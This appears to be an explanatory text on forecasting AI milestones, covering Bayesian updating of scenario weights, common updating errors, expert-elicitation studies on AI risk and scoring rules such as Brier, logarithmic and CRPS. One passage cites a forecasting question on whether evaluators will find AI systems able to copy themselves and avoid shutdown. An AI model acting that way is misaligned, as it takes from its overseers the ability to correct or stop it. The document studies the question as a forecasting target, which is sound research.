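The forecaster starts with a 31% chance of a winner within three years. After each piece of news, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the scenario weights and the mixture formula to turn those weights into a new forecast. The arithmetic takes a minute, and the hard part is judging how probable the news was under each scenario without counting anything twice.

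### A good result and a quiet year

Suppose the foundation has published some practice problems, and the forecaster asks whether any laboratory will present a system that solves half of the hard ones at next month's main conference. The forecaster gives this a probability of 0.8 in the fast scenario, where the laboratories are close, and 0.1 in the slow one, where the fix works only on easy problems. Under "none of these", the forecaster gives it 0.4, because some other method might work. At the conference, a laboratory presents such a system.

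| Scenario | Weight before | Likelihood of the result | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| None of these | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The products sum to 0.39, the probability the forecaster implicitly gave the result before the conference. Dividing each product by 0.39 makes the weights sum to one again. The three-year chance is now 0.41 × 78% + 0.51 × 27% + 0.08 × 6%, or about 46%.

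The fast scenario's weight has doubled and the slow scenario's has fallen by three quarters, but the weight on "none of these" has hardly changed. A scenario gains weight only if the news was more probable under it than the average of 0.39, and under "none of these" the probability was 0.4.

If no laboratory had presented such a system, the likelihoods would have been 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the three-year chance would have dropped to 21%. Before the conference, the forecaster therefore had a 39% chance of moving to 47% and a 61% chance of moving to 21%, which averages to 31%. Under Bayes' rule, this average must equal the current forecast, so forecasters who expect next month's news to raise their forecast on average should raise it today.

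The calculation changes the weight on each scenario but not the chance of a winner within it. That is right only if the practice result is evidence solely about which scenario is under way. Under "none of these", a good practice score probably also means that somebody is closer to winning. If the forecaster raised the annual hazard in that scenario from 10% to 15%, the overall three-year chance of a winner would be 52%.

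A year without a winner is evidence too. The chance of no winner in the first year was 60% in the fast scenario, 90% under "none of these" and 98% in the slow one. Applying the same steps to the original weights moves them from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.14, 0.52 and 0.34. This doesn't refute the researcher's account, the fast scenario, but it reduces its weight by almost a third. The chance of a winner in the following year drops from 13.6% to 11.4%, and it would also fall under Laplace's rule. The chance of a winner by the original deadline, now two years away, is 20%.

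### Mistakes in the likelihoods

The 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 are useful because the forecaster wrote them down before the conference. Afterwards, someone who favours the slow scenario can argue that practice problems are always easier than the real test, and that the result had a 0.4 chance in that scenario too. With that change, the forecast rises only to 39%.

People can do this without being dishonest. For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics and reported them in *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, many of the experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. They also based their odds almost entirely on the assumption that their own view of the world was correct. Someone who does this with the prize sees that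 the practice result fits the fast scenario but doesn't check how well it fits the others, which also affects the size of the update.

To limit hindsight bias, forecasters can record, when they write the scenarios, how likely each possible piece of evidence would be under each one. They can also check that the possible updated forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the current forecast. When evidence arrives that nobody anticipated, a colleague who hasn't heard it yet can estimate how likely it would be under each scenario.

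A different mistake comes from benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the system from the conference also does well on a second set of problems, and the forecaster gives this the same three likelihoods and updates again. The three-year chance jumps to 58%, and after five such benchmarks it reaches 75%. The forecaster has used the common rule for several pieces of evidence,

$$P(S_i\mid E_1,\dots,E_k)\;\propto\;P(S_i)\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(E_j\mid S_i)$$

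which requires the results to be independent of each other once we know which scenario holds, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, point out when they set up the rule. Benchmark scores rarely meet that condition. A system that does well on one set of hard problems will probably do well on the next, whichever scenario is true.

The forecaster should instead estimate how probable the second result was under each scenario, *given the first*. If the estimates are 0.95 in the fast scenario, 0.9 under "none of these" and 0.8 in the slow one, the second benchmark moves the forecast only from 47% to 48%. When nobody can estimate these probabilities, it is safer to choose one benchmark or a combined index, such as Epoch AI's, in advance and treat it as a single piece of evidence.

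A forecaster can also count evidence twice when the scenario already reflects it. The researcher wrote the fast scenario because two laboratories seemed close to a fix. If that impression came from a paper published in March, a forecaster who reads the scenario in April and then updates on the paper raises the forecast twice for the same evidence. Every scenario should therefore include a date and a list of the main results its author knew about, and the forecaster should update only on later news. Alternatively, the forecaster can include the March paper in the likelihoods, but then has to start from the weights that seemed reasonable in February.

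The last problem arises when something happens that none of the scenarios allowed for. Bayes' rule compares the scenarios only with each other, so it favours whichever one gave the event the highest probability, even if that probability was low. Suppose a hobbyist nearly passes the test by letting an old system make a billion guesses. If this had a probability of 0.01 in the fast scenario and 0.001 in the slow one, the odds shift tenfold towards the fast scenario, even though the event has nothing to do with the researcher's fix and suggests that both scenarios missed something.

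Keeping "none of these" on the list limits how far the practice result moves the forecast. Without it, the fast and slow scenarios would have started at 0.4 and 0.6, and the result would have raised the forecast from 35% to 67%. It is hard to assign a likelihood to an option with no story, but past cases can help. If a system had solved half of the hard practice problems at a similar stage in 16 of 40 earlier challenges, 0.4 would be a sensible likelihood.

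The forecaster should also check the sum of the products, which was 0.39 for the practice result. If the sum is tiny, the news was very unlikely under every scenario, and the list of scenarios needs rewriting. A new scenario should take its weight from "none of these", which included it before anyone described it.

However, adding scenarios can inflate the total probability that experts assign. Around the time of a Quebec referendum, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into many detailed branches. Their probabilities added up to 1 for the basic question but averaged a total of 1.58 for the branches, Collins reports. The more open-minded experts, who could imagine more of the branches, reached 2.09. Scaling the numbers back down to 1 didn't fix them, and these experts ended up no more accurate than their less open-minded colleagues.

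### Where the base rate comes in

The forecaster still has the statistical baselines for the prize, 25% from the count of 40 earlier challenges and 21% from Laplace's rule. The forecaster can combine them with the scenarios in several ways, which give different answers.

One way to update a scenario's probability is to start from the base rate and treat the expert's reasons as evidence. The forecaster needs to know how often experts gave similar reasons before earlier successes and failures. Suppose researchers met 10 of 40 past challenges, a base rate of 25%. If someone had announced a promising fix for 8 of the 10 challenges they met and 10 of the 30 they didn't, then researchers met 8 of the 18 challenges with a promising fix, and the forecast rises to 44%. But if someone had announced a fix for 24 of the 30 failures, the figure is 8 of 32, and the forecast stays at 25% because promising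 fixes were equally common before successes and failures.

The original scenario prior was quite modest, because moving from 25% to 31% means treating the researcher's account as about 1.3 times as likely to appear before a success as before a failure.

The forecaster can also start from the scenarios and use the base rate as a check. This suits a milestone with few comparable cases, or one where something important has changed. The check has to use data that wasn't already used to build the scenarios. The forecaster chose a 10% hazard for "none of these" because it was close to the rate in the 40 challenges, so a mixture near 25% would be no surprise. Laplace's 21% is a better check because it depends on the prize's own ten years without a winner. To bring the mixture down to 21% by moving weight to "none of these", the forecaster would have to cut the fast scenario from 20% to about 1%.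 Few people who had listened to the researcher would cut it that far, but those who don't should be able to explain why ten years without a winner doesn't persuade them.

The third option is to average 31% and 21%, which gives 26% using either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds. Equal weights are a convention, so the average is hard to justify from first principles, but it is reasonable for someone who can't tell which method to trust more.

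The forecaster should average the scenario forecast with Laplace's figure before applying the news from the conference. That average is 26%. In the scenario calculation, the practice result was 1.9 times as probable if somebody would win within three years as if nobody would. Multiplying the odds of the 26% forecast by 1.9 gives about 41%. Averaging after the conference gives 34%, which in effect ignores half the news. The scenario forecast has by then risen to 47%, but Laplace's figure is still 21% because the rule takes no account of practice problems.

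The best evidence for starting from the base rate comes from the same IARPA tournament that tested scenario training. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 10% in each of the tournament's four seasons. The training taught comparison classes, averaging and updating together, so the effect of the starting point can't be separated from the rest. For the prize, the first method is the most attractive if somebody can do the historical work, because it estimates how much weight an expert's enthusiasm deserves. Otherwise, starting from the scenarios and explaining any large gap from the base rate is more informative than averaging the two, which hides the disagreement.

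### How far people move

Tetlock used terms from an Isaiah Berlin essay to place his experts on a scale from *hedgehogs*, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, to *foxes*, who draw on many smaller ideas and are more willing to change their minds. He compared how much the experts revised their probabilities after a surprising result with how much Bayes' rule required, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes made about 59% of the required revision and hedgehogs about 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs revised in the wrong direction.

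Under Bayes' rule, the probability for the prize should rise from 31% to 47%, but a typical fox would raise it only to about 40% and a typical hedgehog to 34%.

The experts often justified not updating by saying that their prediction had nearly come true, though Collins notes that almost none of them said the same of people who had predicted the opposite. An AI expert whose date has passed can always say that the breakthrough is only a little late, and sometimes this will be true. A forecaster who has written down in advance that a quiet year lowers the probability of the fast scenario from 0.2 to 0.14 has already accounted for that possibility.

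Later data suggest that under-updating may harm accuracy less than those percentages imply. Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 people who worked alone in the tournament, across 481 questions, and recalculated each person's forecasts with every update up to 30% larger or smaller. About 65% of people would have scored better on their final forecasts with larger updates, and 25% with smaller ones. But making everyone's updates 20 to 30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%, while making them smaller worsened it by up to 4%.

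A separate test gave the opposite result: most people's forecasts moved too much by the standard of Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the total movement in a series of forecasts should match, on average, the uncertainty it removes, so someone who starts at 95% should rarely change their forecast much. Both results can be true, since a person can overreact to one headline and then underreact to the next important development.

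Unlike Tetlock's experts, these volunteers chose to enter a contest, saw their scores and could revise whenever they liked, all of which should have helped them. The measures also differ, since Tetlock compared people with their own stated odds, while Atanasov and colleagues asked whether moving their forecasts further would have improved the volunteers' scores.

The most accurate people in the tournament made frequent, small updates. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters, who worked in teams, made about five and moved by 11 points. Accurate people moved less because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, which is a good reason to spend time on the prior. Shrinking the updates made scores worse, so the finding is not a reason to update cautiously.

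The tournament's questions mostly concerned slow-moving political events, where small pieces of evidence arrived steadily. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where a few announcements carry most of the information, as in clinical drug trials. AI milestones are often more like drug trials. A new system's test results come out on one day, and a forecaster who limits every update to a few percentage points will be slow to react to them.

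### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

An update is useful only if the forecaster has asked a question whose answer matters. The practice problems were a good choice because the answer was uncertain and the scenarios disagreed about it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such questions systematically for a much harder subject, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

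The researchers, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the probability of extinction, then named events, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that estimate. These events formed a *conditional tree*, whose branches show the new probability if an event does or doesn't happen. The team turned the interviews into 75 questions with verifiable answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team then chose 13 to examine at greater length.

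To rank them, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's *value of information*, the amount by which the answer would be expected to change a person's forecast. Let $U$ be the final outcome, $C$ the event in the question and $\bar C$ its absence. The share of the uncertainty about $U$ that the answer would remove is

$$\frac{H(P(U))-P(C)\,H(P(U\mid C))-P(\bar C)\,H(P(U\mid \bar C))}{H(P(U))}$$

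where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures uncertainty and is largest at 50%. A dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scores badly, and so does a likely event that would change nobody's mind. For the prize, the practice result would remove about 6% of the uncertainty about a winner within three years.

That would put it near the top of the superforecasters' list. Their best question, which scored 6.3%, was whether by 2050 AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. The best question with a 2030 deadline, which scored 3.6%, was whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money.

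For comparison, the team took popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). This is promising, but the same eight people had helped select the interview questions, while the platform questions had been chosen mainly for their popularity. Single answers also strongly affected the scores. One superforecaster gave the event in the question about voting and money a 0.5% chance of happening, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. This answer accounts for most of the question's score.

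The study also shows how badly separate updates can add up. The superforecasters gave four of the top questions individually, and on average the four events would have multiplied the risk of extinction by about 13, 2, 23 and 2. Treating them as independent would multiply the risk by roughly 1,400 if all four happened, turning 0.25% into more than 350%. McCaslin and colleagues then asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of the four events. The combinations covered every possibility, and the form showed people the overall risk that their answers implied. With all four events, the risk rose by a factor of 10.7. (Some of the gap comes from averaging extreme individual answers, so it isn't a clean measure of correlation.)

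Between the two surveys, about seven months apart, the average forecast of overall extinction risk rose from 0.25% to 0.94% because two people roughly quadrupled their forecasts. They may have been reacting to events. Thinking through 16 scenarios may also have made extinction seem more likely, and the study can't separate the two effects.

### An argument that moved few people

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same measure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which reports an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions, mostly with 2030 deadlines, whose answers would change their minds about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.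 The definition of catastrophe included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so even this small movement partly reflects news from outside the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why the forecasts moved so little.

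One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Questions that can be expected to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts are hard to find, because the groups must disagree about the answer. If both give an event the same probability, learning whether it happened leaves each group's forecast unchanged on average, so the gap can't be expected to shrink. These groups disagreed more about the distant future. Both expected powerful AI by 2100, with medians near 90%, but the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

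Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. A respected colleague who becomes worried probably has a reason. But ten colleagues who have read the same report provide roughly one piece of evidence, and updating on each one separately repeats the mistake described above for correlated benchmarks. The institute didn't ask how the questions were correlated, so nobody knows how the participants should react in 2030 if several questions resolve together.

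This stubbornness isn't unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Lasting disagreement doesn't prove that either side was irrational, because two people can both follow Bayes' rule and stay far apart if they start far apart and the evidence is weak. Discussion therefore can't be relied on to correct bad starting weights in a scenario prior, and the evidence that would correct them may arrive too late.

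### Conditional forecasts by AI systems

Every likelihood in the update is a conditional forecast, and people find it exhausting to make many of them. Four yes-or-no events already required 16 combinations. AI systems don't get tired, and Alexander points out that ten events, with their 1,024 combinations, would only raise the computing bill somewhat. Companies already sell this service. A forecaster could therefore ask an AI system for all the joint probabilities the adversarial collaboration left out.

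The quality of the answers is uncertain, and in November 2026 Alexander still listed conditional forecasting as a challenge. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark was due in a few months.

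The arithmetic of updating is no longer an obstacle. Filbry and colleagues gave language models a prior and a series of experimental results from an invented world of proteins, then compared the models' answers with the exact posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data, and those that could also run code came close even where no exact formula exists. But the invented world had known rules that determined how probable each result was. Nobody has such rules for the prize, and an AI system that applies Bayes' rule perfectly will still forecast badly if its likelihoods are wrong.

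The wording of the request also matters. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting tool, describes one function for questions about how the world might turn out and another for questions about something the user controls. Suppose the foundation pays a laboratory to train a system on the practice problems until it solves half of the hard ones. The result looks the same as the one at the conference, but it is likely in every scenario, including the slow one, so the forecaster should leave the weights almost unchanged and ask separately whether the foundation's money has made a winner more likely.

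## Scoring forecasts of milestones and dates

Once the three years are over, an analyst can compare the forecaster's original 31% with the 21% from Laplace's rule. A win and no win were both possible under each forecast, so the outcome alone can't prove either one right or wrong. The analyst needs a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number.

### Scores for yes-or-no milestones

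The most common rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by "playing the system". For a yes-or-no event, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(p-y)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's original version, which the IARPA tournament used, runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". Halving those scores converts them to the scale from 0 to 1.

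The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows both scores for the prize, calculated from the unrounded baseline of 3/14 (about 21.4%).

| Forecast | Brier, somebody wins | Brier, nobody wins | Log, somebody wins | Log, nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario prior, 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Laplace's rule, 21% | 0.62 | 0.05 | 1.54 | 0.24 |

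Both are *proper scoring rules*: forecasters do best, in expectation, by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a win is $q$ but reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only if $p=q$, so reporting their true belief gives the lowest, and best, expected score. Some scores that look just as sensible lack this property. If the analyst used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was 31% would expect a score of 0.43 from reporting 31% but a better score of 0.31 from reporting zero.

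The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on extreme forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four sets of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite because it had given a probability of zero to an event that happened. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because it has a direct meaning in terms of probability. Proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025), so the analyst should choose the rule before seeing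 the results.

The logarithmic score is also related to Bayes' rule, because the difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If somebody wins the prize, that ratio is 31 to 21.4, or 1.45. An analyst who initially thought the two numbers were equally likely to be the true chance would then put 59% on the scenario prior. If nobody wins, the analyst would put 47% on it.

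### How many questions it takes

If the true chance of a win is 30%, the scenario prior is almost exactly right. The baseline will still score better 70% of the time, because the most likely result is that nobody wins. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the scenario prior scores better only 62% of the time.

On any one question, the expected advantage of the scenario prior is the difference between the squared errors of the two probabilities, $(0.214-0.30)^2-(0.31-0.30)^2$, or about 0.007. The advantage that the analyst observes varies far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.088. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides that by $\sqrt n$. For the expected advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the analyst needs

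$$n=\frac{4q(1-q)}{(q-m)^2}$$

questions, where $q$ is the true chance and $m$ is the midpoint between the two forecasts. Here $m$ is 26.2%, so $n$ is about 590. Even then, the observed advantage would fall short of the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of passing it takes roughly 1,200 questions.

The formula includes the midpoint because, of two fixed forecasts, the higher one gets the better Brier score only if events happen more often than the midpoint. It takes fewer questions to distinguish forecasts that are further apart. If the forecasts are 41% and 25% and the true chance is 41%, about 150 questions are enough. If the forecasts are 60% and 20% and the true chance is 60%, 24 are enough.

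These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, which AI milestones are far from being. One new model can break records on ten benchmarks in a day. Laboratories use similar methods and buy similar chips, so a breakthrough in methods or a chip shortage affects most milestones together. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) give an example from economics in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark of AI systems' forecasting ability. A forecaster has to allow for the strong correlation between a record stock market and a recession.

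If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 590 questions are worth about ten, and no number of extra questions can raise the total above ten. An analyst therefore learns more from forecasts made in several different periods than from hundreds of questions about the same three years.

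### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score mixes a forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. To separate them, the analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability. If $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts gave the probability $p_k$, a share $\bar y_k$ of those events happened, and a share $\bar y$ of all the events happened, then the average score is

$$\frac1N\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2-\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

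The first term measures miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The middle term, *resolution*, lowers the score. It is large if the events the forecaster gave high probabilities happened much more often than the rest. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on how often the events happened, so it is the same for every forecaster.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, scored the median forecasts from AI Impacts' first survey for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90% and judged which tasks had become feasible.

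| Forecast | Tasks | Judged feasible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All | 32 | 10 | 31% |

The average Brier score is 0.21. Another version of the post gives 0.19, but recalculating from the published forecasts and verdicts gives 0.21. By the formula, miscalibration adds 0.018, resolution subtracts 0.021, and uncertainty adds 0.215, so nearly all of the score reflects the questions rather than the experts. More than 70% of the resolution comes from one task, winning at the World Series of Poker. Some of the miscalibration comes from Levermore's rounding, which turned a forecast of 10% within five years and 50% within ten into 10% within five and a half years.

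With so few forecasts, the choice of groups can change the split between miscalibration and resolution. Dimitriadis and colleagues find the groups from the data by assuming that events given higher probabilities happen more often.

### Skill scores and the choice of baseline

A *skill score* compares a forecaster's average score $S$ with that of a baseline on the same questions:

$$1-\frac{S}{S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

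A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative score. If the true chance of a win is 30%, the scenario prior's long-run skill score against Laplace's rule is only about 0.03, even though the prior is nearly the best possible forecast.

The analyst has to average the Brier scores across questions before dividing to get a skill score. On the prize question alone, the scenario prior's skill score is 23% if somebody wins and −109% if nobody does. If the analyst instead averaged the skill scores from each question, a forecaster who thought the probability was 31% would do best by reporting 3%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes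 negligible with many independent forecasts.

The baseline matters at least as much as the formula. The forecasts in Levermore's study look very different beside three simple alternatives.

| Baseline | Its Brier score | Experts' skill score |
|---|---|---|
| No task becomes feasible | 0.31 | 32% |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 | 15% |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 | 1% |

The experts can look useful or nearly worthless, depending on which baseline the analyst publishes. The 31% baseline is unfair to them because nobody in 2016 knew that 10 of the 32 tasks would become feasible. The 50% baseline is too easy to beat, since few people would expect half of a list of hard problems to be solved within six years. It is still a popular choice. For example, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* compares the platform's Brier scores with 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

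Brier distinguished a frequency known in advance from one known only afterwards. In an example with ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 2. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, while one based on a long-run rate of 20% would have scored 0.44. The gap is small because the climate is stable. For AI milestones, the rate over the next few years is much of what forecasters disagree about, so a baseline that uses the rate from the results already contains the answer to the hardest part of the question.

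### Scores for dates and quantities

A yes-or-no score ignores how close a forecast came. If a system passes the foundation's test a week after the deadline, the forecaster gets the same score as if nobody had ever passed. To score the whole distribution of dates, the analyst can use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). If $F(t)$ is the forecast chance of a winner by time $t$, and somebody wins at time $T$, the score is

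$$\int_0^\infty \left(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{T\le t\}\right)^2dt$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{T\le t\}$ is 0 before the win and 1 from then on, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. The CRPS is also proper. If the forecast is a single date, the score is how many years off that date was.

For the prize, the analyst can approximate the integral by adding the Brier scores for deadlines at the end of years one, two and three.

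| Outcome | Scenario prior | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Win in year 1 | 1.81 | 2.17 |
| Win in year 2 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Win in year 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| No win by then | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Early wins produce the worst scores because both forecasts gave them little probability.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* criticises the CRPS for favouring outcomes near the median of a forecast, however little probability the forecaster put there. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a win in exactly 2 years and 50% to a win in exactly 20. The CRPS is 4.5 if the win comes after 2 years, and also 4.5 if it comes after 11, which the forecaster had ruled out. This matters for scenario priors because a mixture of a fast scenario and a slow one can have this shape. The logarithmic score, which for dates uses the probability density at the actual date, would sharply distinguish a win after 2 years from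 one after 11.

Surveys such as LEAP often collect percentiles instead of a full curve. For these, the analyst can use the *quantile loss*, also called the pinball loss. If a forecaster's $\alpha$ quantile is $z$ and the result is $x$, the loss in the version given by *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* is

$$2\left(\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}-\alpha\right)(z-x)$$

For the 75th percentile, the penalty for each point the forecast is too low is three times the penalty for each point it is too high. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by naming the value they think the result has a 25% chance of exceeding.

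Suppose an expert gives 40%, 55% and 70% as the three quartiles for next year's best score on a benchmark. If the best score is 50%, the losses are 5, 5 and 10, which average 6.7. If it is 75%, the losses are 17.5, 20 and 7.5, which average 15. Averaged over many percentiles, the loss approximates the CRPS. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes a related score for a single range, which is the range's width plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. Because width counts against the forecast, an expert can't get a good score just by giving a range wide enough to be sure of containing the result.

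### Milestones that nobody has reached yet

Suppose an analyst scores a batch of three-year forecasts after one year. A question like the prize can settle as "yes" on any day but as "no" only at the deadline. Every question settled in the first year is therefore a "yes", and whoever gave the highest probabilities gets the best score.

If each of 100 milestones has a 30% chance of being reached, an enthusiast who always says 95% has an average Brier score of 0.0025 on the milestones that researchers reach, compared with 0.48 for a forecaster who always says 31%. Over all 100 milestones, the enthusiast scores 0.63 and the other forecaster 0.21.

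Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the same effect in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, using a simulation with 10,000 observations. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the same forecasts. The average squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On only the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. Lerch and colleagues argue that the public makes the same selection when it pays attention to whoever predicted a financial crisis. Forecasters who expect this have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will check their forecasts if nothing happens.

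The remedy is to score every question in the original set as of a single cut-off date. After one year, the analyst scores each forecaster's probability of success within one year, which is another reason to ask for several deadlines at the start. If a forecaster gave a full curve, the analyst can compute the CRPS only up to the cut-off, as in the table for the prize. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast receives $-\log(1-F(\tau))$ if nobody has reached the milestone by time $\tau$.

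In *Countdown Regression* (2018), Avati and colleagues proposed a *survival-CRPS* and called it proper. It uses the full CRPS if the event has happened, and otherwise counts only the probability placed before the cut-off. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) disputes that it is proper. In the prize example, with a cut-off at three years, the forecast probability of a win by year four affects the score only if somebody has won by the cut-off, and then the best value is 100%. A forecaster can therefore improve the expected score by claiming that a win is certain by year four. Stopping the integral at the cut-off in every case removes this incentive. When cut-offs differ between questions, an analyst can use the more general method in Jonkers's *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026), which converts each forecast into a forecast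 of what the analyst will be able to observe.

Until a question from a prediction market or forecasting platform resolves, *ForecastBench* scores each forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast. This gives an early result, but an expert who knows something the crowd doesn't will score poorly until the outcome is known.

### Vague criteria and rare events

A forecast's score can depend on how the person judging it interprets the milestone. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 60% chance that deep learning would bring progress on the video game StarCraft. Brundage marked the forecast false but noted that it would have been true on a plausible reading of the original wording. The Brier score would then have been 0.16 instead of 0.36.

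The 2016 survey had this problem throughout, because it asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody outside the laboratories can check that, so Levermore counted public achievements and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks met. In February 2023, one task judged unmet was writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks. Reversing that one judgment would raise the experts' average score from 0.21 to 0.24.

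The mix of questions can also decide the result before anyone makes a forecast. Suppose an analyst asks about 100 dramatic events in the coming month, and five happen. The no-change rule, which gives each event a probability of zero, scores 0.05. A forecaster with insight identifies 20 events as more likely, gives each a 20% chance, and gives each of the others 2%. Four of the 20 happen, as does one of the other 80. The forecaster scores 0.042, only 0.008 better than the no-change rule, though both scores look very good against a baseline of 0.25.

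A set of questions about whether AI systems will break benchmark records within a year would have the opposite bias, and the no-change rule would score badly. An analyst should therefore fix the rule for selecting questions in advance and report results for short and long deadlines separately. The logarithmic score is also more informative than the Brier score for rare events. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.998, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

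### Counting the milestones that should have arrived

In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) took the milestone forecasts from the 2016 survey and their own 2019 survey, and checked whether about as many milestones had arrived by 1 January 2022 as those forecasts implied. This check is simpler and needs no scoring rule.

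For each milestone, they fitted a curve to the combined forecast and read off the probability of success by that date. They then used those probabilities to simulate which milestones had been reached, and counted them. Repeating this 10,000 times showed the range of totals to expect if the forecasts were right.

| Survey | Average simulated total | 95% range | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
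| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

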